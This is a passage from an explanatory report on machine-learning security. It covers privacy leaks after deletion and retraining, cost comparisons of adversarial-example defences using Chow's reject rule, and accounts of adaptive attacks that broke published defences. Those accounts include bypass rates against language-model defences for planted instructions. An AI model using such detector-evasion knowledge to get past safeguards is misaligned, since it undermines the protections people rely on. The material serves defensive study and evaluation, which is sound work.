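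The effect is often local. For one image, deleting ten carefully chosen others raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%. In principle, an attacker who had contributed those ten could request their deletion to expose the target. Finding the right ten would be difficult in practice, because Carlini and colleagues needed results from a huge number of small models to find them.

Borkar and colleagues observed the same kind of effect in language models. Removing some people's email addresses and retraining made it possible to extract other people's addresses. In both studies the models were retrained without the deleted records, so better unlearning methods wouldn't solve the problem.

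This limits what any audit can show. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that an audit measures only what leaks now, not everything the model has memorised. A patient with a low risk score today may have a high one after other patients withdraw, so the hospital would have to repeat the audit after every round of deletions. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for any dataset, including the one left after a deletion, as long as the hospital retrains with the same protection.

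### Disclosed data can't be recalled

The timing of an audit matters more for leaks than for most other faults. If the hospital finds the problem before anyone outside has used the model, it can delete the letters, retrain and audit again, and no patient is harmed. After release, the same steps protect patients only from future queries, because anyone who has already seen a diagnosis still knows it.

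The value of a late repair depends on how the hospital released the model. If people can only query it on the hospital's server, replacing it stops further leaks from the old version. If the hospital published the parameters, copies of the old model still work, and their owners can take as long as they like to extract letters. *VaultGemma* makes a similar point about developers who apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, and the model retains anything it memorised in pretraining.

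Publishing a repaired model can also reveal what changed. Someone with both versions can compare their answers, and a letter that only the old model completes is probably one that the hospital deleted. Borkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning made membership inference easier. Differential privacy limits how much this comparison can reveal, but the limit rises with each release. If two models are trained on the same letters with an $\varepsilon$ of 2 each, the combined limit for someone who sees both is 4.

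People can't take back leaked information, but they can sometimes make it useless. A bank can cancel a card number and an employee can change a password, so detecting these leaks quickly may prevent most of the harm. This remedy isn't available for a leaked diagnosis, because the patient can't change it.

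## Which strategy leaves the fewest errors, and under what conditions?

If attacks are rare, detection alone usually gives the fewest wrong answers, but it leaves some inputs unanswered. Detect-then-repair is better when leaving an input unanswered is harmful. Auto-repair does best when a large share of inputs is manipulated, or when a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake. This comparison covers inputs to a trained model, where the same attack can be used against all three strategies.

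### Why published scores don't compare

Researchers usually report robust accuracy for auto-repair, the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate for auto-detection, and the attack's remaining success rate for detect-then-repair. Suppose three defences score 60%, 90% and 46% on these measures. The highest score, 90%, is the share of manipulated inputs that the defence flags, which doesn't show how many the system answers correctly. The 46% is the share of attacks that still succeed, so the system answers at most 54% of manipulated inputs correctly. The true share may be lower, because an attack can fail and still make the answer wrong, as with the Slack agent that recovered only a third of its lost performance. None of the three figures shows how many mistakes the defence makes on clean inputs.

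In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) tried to convert attack limits and measures to a common basis, and added footnotes to their tables where the measures still differed.

Scores also differ in how they treat abstention. Ordinary robust accuracy counts every abstention as an error, while a common measure for detectors counts abstaining on an altered image as a success. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that the second measure can be misleading. On handwritten digits, a method called CCAT scored 75.50% by that measure and rejected only 1.82% of clean images. But an attacker who only wanted to stop the system from working could make it abstain on 99.30% of the test images by changing brightness values by at most 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1.

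### Errors, abstentions and Chow's rule

A fairer comparison counts the wrong answers and adds the cost of the abstentions:

$$\text{total cost} = E + cN$$

$E$ is the number of wrong answers, $N$ is the number of abstentions, and $c$ is the weight of one abstention relative to one error. If $c$ is 0.1, ten abstentions are as bad as one error.

The right value of $c$ depends on how the system is used. In the earlier examples, it would be small for the door of a building and close to 1 for a car at a junction. Vassilev and colleagues likewise decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends so much on the use.

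Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers when designing a system to recognise characters. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the best rule for abstaining. The rule, given earlier, is to abstain if the most likely class has a probability of at most $1-c$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in this form, with the penalty for an error set to 1.

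*ATRO* (2020) points out that with two classes, abstaining is never better than predicting the likelier class if $c$ is 0.5 or more, because that class is right at least half the time. With ten classes, the equivalent limit is 0.9.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the classifier's probabilities are correct. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn against using it with probabilities estimated from data, which are the only kind a real classifier has. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class to reduce the damage from errors in these estimates. Better estimates and separate thresholds don't help much if an attacker can make the classifier 99% confident in a wrong label, such as "speed limit".

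However, the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If $c$ is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the most likely class has a probability of 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. An operator can therefore apply the rule to a whole group of inputs, such as everything a detector flags, by measuring how often the model is wrong on that group.

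### Ten thousand photographs

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 photographs, 100 of which an attacker has manipulated. All rates in this example are assumed. The ordinary model misclassifies 5% of clean photographs and all manipulated ones. The robust model misclassifies 12% of clean photographs and 40% of manipulated ones. The detector flags 5% of clean photographs and 90% of manipulated ones. It is no more likely to flag a clean photograph that the model would get wrong than one it would get right.

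| Strategy | Errors on clean photographs | Errors on manipulated photographs | Total errors | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 495 | 100 | 595 | 0 |
| Auto-repair: robust model for everything | 1,188 | 40 | 1,228 | 0 |
| Detection only: abstain on flagged photographs | 470 | 10 | 480 | 585 |
| Detect-then-repair: robust model for flagged photographs | 530 | 46 | 576 | 0 |

Auto-repair prevents 60 errors on manipulated photographs but adds 693 on clean ones, so it makes about twice as many errors as the undefended model. Detect-then-repair prevents 54 successful attacks and adds only 35 errors on clean photographs. It still makes only 19 fewer errors in total than the undefended model, because ordinary mistakes outnumber successful attacks.

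Detection only makes about 95 fewer errors than detect-then-repair but abstains 585 times. It therefore has the lower total cost if one abstention costs less than

$$\frac{95.4}{585} \approx 0.16$$

of an error, or if one error is worse than about six abstentions. This is Chow's rule applied to the flagged photographs as a group. The robust model gets about 16% of them wrong, so the system should use its answers if an abstention costs more than that.

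Detect-then-repair does better than auto-repair here because it uses the robust model only where that model is likely to help. Switching to the robust model reduces the chance of error by 60 percentage points on a manipulated photograph but raises it by 7 points on a clean one. If $q$ is the chance that a photograph is manipulated, the switch pays when

$$0.60\,q > 0.07\,(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above about 10.4%. Of the flagged photographs, 15.4% are manipulated, so using the robust model for them is worthwhile. Of all the photographs, only 1% are.

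A detector that catches fewer attacks can therefore leave fewer errors. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the detection rate from 90% to 70% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 1%. The detector then misses 20 more manipulated photographs but sends 396 fewer clean ones to the robust model. Detect-then-repair makes 560 errors in total instead of 576.

### When the attacker avoids the detector

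If an adaptive attacker gets all 100 manipulated photographs past the original detector, detect-then-repair makes 630 errors, 35 more than with no defence, because the detector still sends clean photographs to the less accurate model. Detection alone makes 570 errors and abstains on 495 photographs, all of them clean. Auto-repair still makes 1,228 errors because it doesn't use the detector.

Even a complete failure of the detector isn't enough to make auto-repair the best choice if only 1% of photographs are manipulated. With a larger share $\pi$, auto-repair makes fewer errors than detect-then-repair when

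$$0.12(1-\pi) + 0.40\,\pi < 0.0535(1-\pi) + \pi.$$

Detect-then-repair has an error rate of 0.0535 on clean photographs, most of which it sends to the ordinary model. Auto-repair makes fewer errors than detect-then-repair once about 10% of photographs are manipulated.

So far, every error has counted equally. But letting an impostor into a building is usually worse than misreading an employee's badge. The last column of the table shows how harmful each successful attack must be for auto-repair to be the best strategy when 1% of photographs are manipulated.

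| Manipulated photographs the detector catches | Share of manipulated photographs above which auto-repair wins | Cost of a successful attack above which auto-repair wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 110 ordinary errors |
| 50% | 18% | 22 ordinary errors |
| 0% | 10% | 11 ordinary errors |

A photo-sorting service is unlikely to reach any of these limits. A system that controls access to a vault could easily exceed the last one, although it could also abstain often without much harm.

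### Measured models in place of assumed ones

In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) measured a pair of CIFAR-10 models similar to the assumed ones. The ordinary model classified 95.28% of clean images correctly, but none under AutoAttack. The robust model classified 83.53% of clean images correctly, and 40.75% under AutoAttack. The table uses these accuracies and those given earlier for the best current models, with the same assumed detector and 100 manipulated images in 10,000. The figures for the current models are based on the assumption that the ordinary one misclassifies every manipulated image.

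| Models | Errors with auto-repair | Errors with detection only | Errors with detect-then-repair | Abstention cost below which detection only wins | Manipulated share above which auto-repair beats detect-then-repair if the attacker avoids the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 1,228 | 480 | 576 | 0.16 | 10% |
| Bai and colleagues' pair | 1,690 | 454 | 589 | 0.23 | 22% |
| Best current models | 658 | 57 | 111 | 0.09 | 7% |

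The order is the same in every row, so it doesn't depend on the exact rates in the example. As robust models improve, answering a flagged image becomes safer, and abstaining is worthwhile only if it carries a lower penalty. Auto-repair also overtakes detect-then-repair at a lower share of attacks.

These totals probably make detect-then-repair look worse than it is, because they assume that one altered image can be as harmful as possible to both models. AutoAttack made a separate set of altered images for each model. Bai and colleagues found that images made to fool the robust model became less harmful as their system relied more on the ordinary one. An attacker who faces both models has to fool either the robust model or both the detector and the ordinary model.

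### Combining the models' answers

Choosing one model or the other for each image isn't the only way to combine them. Bai and colleagues mix the two models' class probabilities:

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and an attacker has altered a stop sign. The ordinary model gives "speed limit" 99% and "stop" 1%, while the robust model gives "stop" 90% and "speed limit" 10%. The mixture gives "stop" about 54%, so its answer is right even though the ordinary model gives the wrong answer 99%.

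This works because the robust model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The average gap between its two highest probabilities was 0.774 on attacked images it classified correctly, but only 0.434 on clean images it misclassified. The ordinary model could therefore often override the robust model's mistakes on clean images.

With a fixed $\alpha$, this is auto-repair. The full system uses a detector to adjust $\alpha$ for each image, which makes it a gradual form of detect-then-repair. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the full system correctly classified 85.21% of clean images and 38.72% of those attacked with AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was ten percentage points higher than that of any model then on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list.

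Bai and colleagues also attacked the detector directly, trying to make it rely on the ordinary model, and trained it on such attacks. They claim robustness only against the kinds of attack used in training, but an attacker can choose another kind.

### Testing detection and correct answers together

Chen and colleagues' measure, total robust loss, comes close to testing both abilities at once. For each image, an attacker looks for the alteration that does the most damage, either by causing a wrong answer or by causing an abstention. A wrong answer costs 1. One version of the measure sets the cost of an abstention at

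$$\ell(r) = \left(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^t,$$

where $r$ is the size of the alteration, $\epsilon$ is the attacker's limit and $t$ controls how quickly the cost falls. If $t$ is 2, abstaining on a clean image costs 1, abstaining halfway to the limit costs 0.25, and abstaining at the limit costs nothing. The reasoning is that a good system should be able to answer correctly when the alteration is small.

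The paper that introduced CPR compared seven methods under attacks adapted to each one. CPR starts with an adversarially trained model and attacks every image with a few small steps. It abstains if the model's answer changes and otherwise returns the answer. On CIFAR-10, the best version of CPR had a loss of 0.429 when abstaining on altered images carried no penalty, compared with 0.500 for the best method that abstained when confidence was low. When the attacker could make changes twice as large, the losses were 0.781 for CPR and 0.849 for the confidence-based method.

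Results depend heavily on how abstentions are scored. The same version of CPR had a robust accuracy of 57.1% when abstaining on altered images carried no penalty, but at most 45.9% when every abstention counted as an error. CCAT's loss on digits rose from 0.168 to 0.926 when abstaining on very small alterations, up to 5% of the attacker's limit, counted as an error.

Unlike the example with 10,000 photographs, total robust loss assumes that someone attacks every image, so an operator would still need to estimate the share of manipulated inputs. The cost function is also a little artificial because it depends on the size of the attacker's alteration, whereas the danger when a car can't read a stop sign depends on the traffic. CPR also takes more computation for every image, clean or altered, because it runs its own attack before producing an output.

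### What happened when other researchers attacked the defences

All these comparisons depend on error rates that hold up against attacks designed for the particular defence. If the developer changes the defence after such a test, the attacker should be allowed to try again, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the 2018 paper circumvented seven of nine defences from a single conference.

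Developers responded by running adaptive attacks themselves, but many of these attacks were weak. They had already tested nearly all of the thirteen defences mentioned earlier this way when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen, usually with simpler attacks than the developers had used. The developers of twelve of the defences replied and agreed that the results were accurate.

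Both auto-repair and detection methods were among the failures. One auto-repair method mixed each image with others before classifying it. Its reported accuracy under an adaptive attack was about 57%, but a better attack reduced this to 43.9%, close to the underlying model's 42.5% without the method. One system with a detector had a reported robust accuracy of 30% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 11%. The developers had tested the system with an attack that tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, although fooling one was enough.

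Detectors are also harder to test in a standard way. Tramèr and colleagues note that automated attacks such as AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many defences that detect altered images. A robust accuracy from RobustBench is therefore usually better evidence than a detection rate from a developer's own test. Automated attacks aren't enough to test auto-repair either. AutoAttack's developers had tried it on four of the same thirteen defences. It only partly succeeded against two of them, which the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

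Recent tests of defences for language models have had similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a 2025 evaluation in which attackers bypassed each of eight defences against planted instructions more than 50% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences tested, although the papers that introduced those defences had reported rates near zero.

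*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that a detector with a 10% better benchmark score is typically not measurably harder to evade. It sees more promise in information that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from, and in disagreement between models. Disagreement may not help against attackers who know all the models, since such attackers defeated Wei and Liu's ensemble every time.

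How researchers combine attacks also affects the result. Suppose one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image always succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

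A defence can score well even against an excellent attack if the test gives it information that it wouldn't have in real use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what information a defence receives during scoring. With the same attack, prompts and defence, the measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four test settings or in none, depending only on which text the researchers put into one part of the defence.
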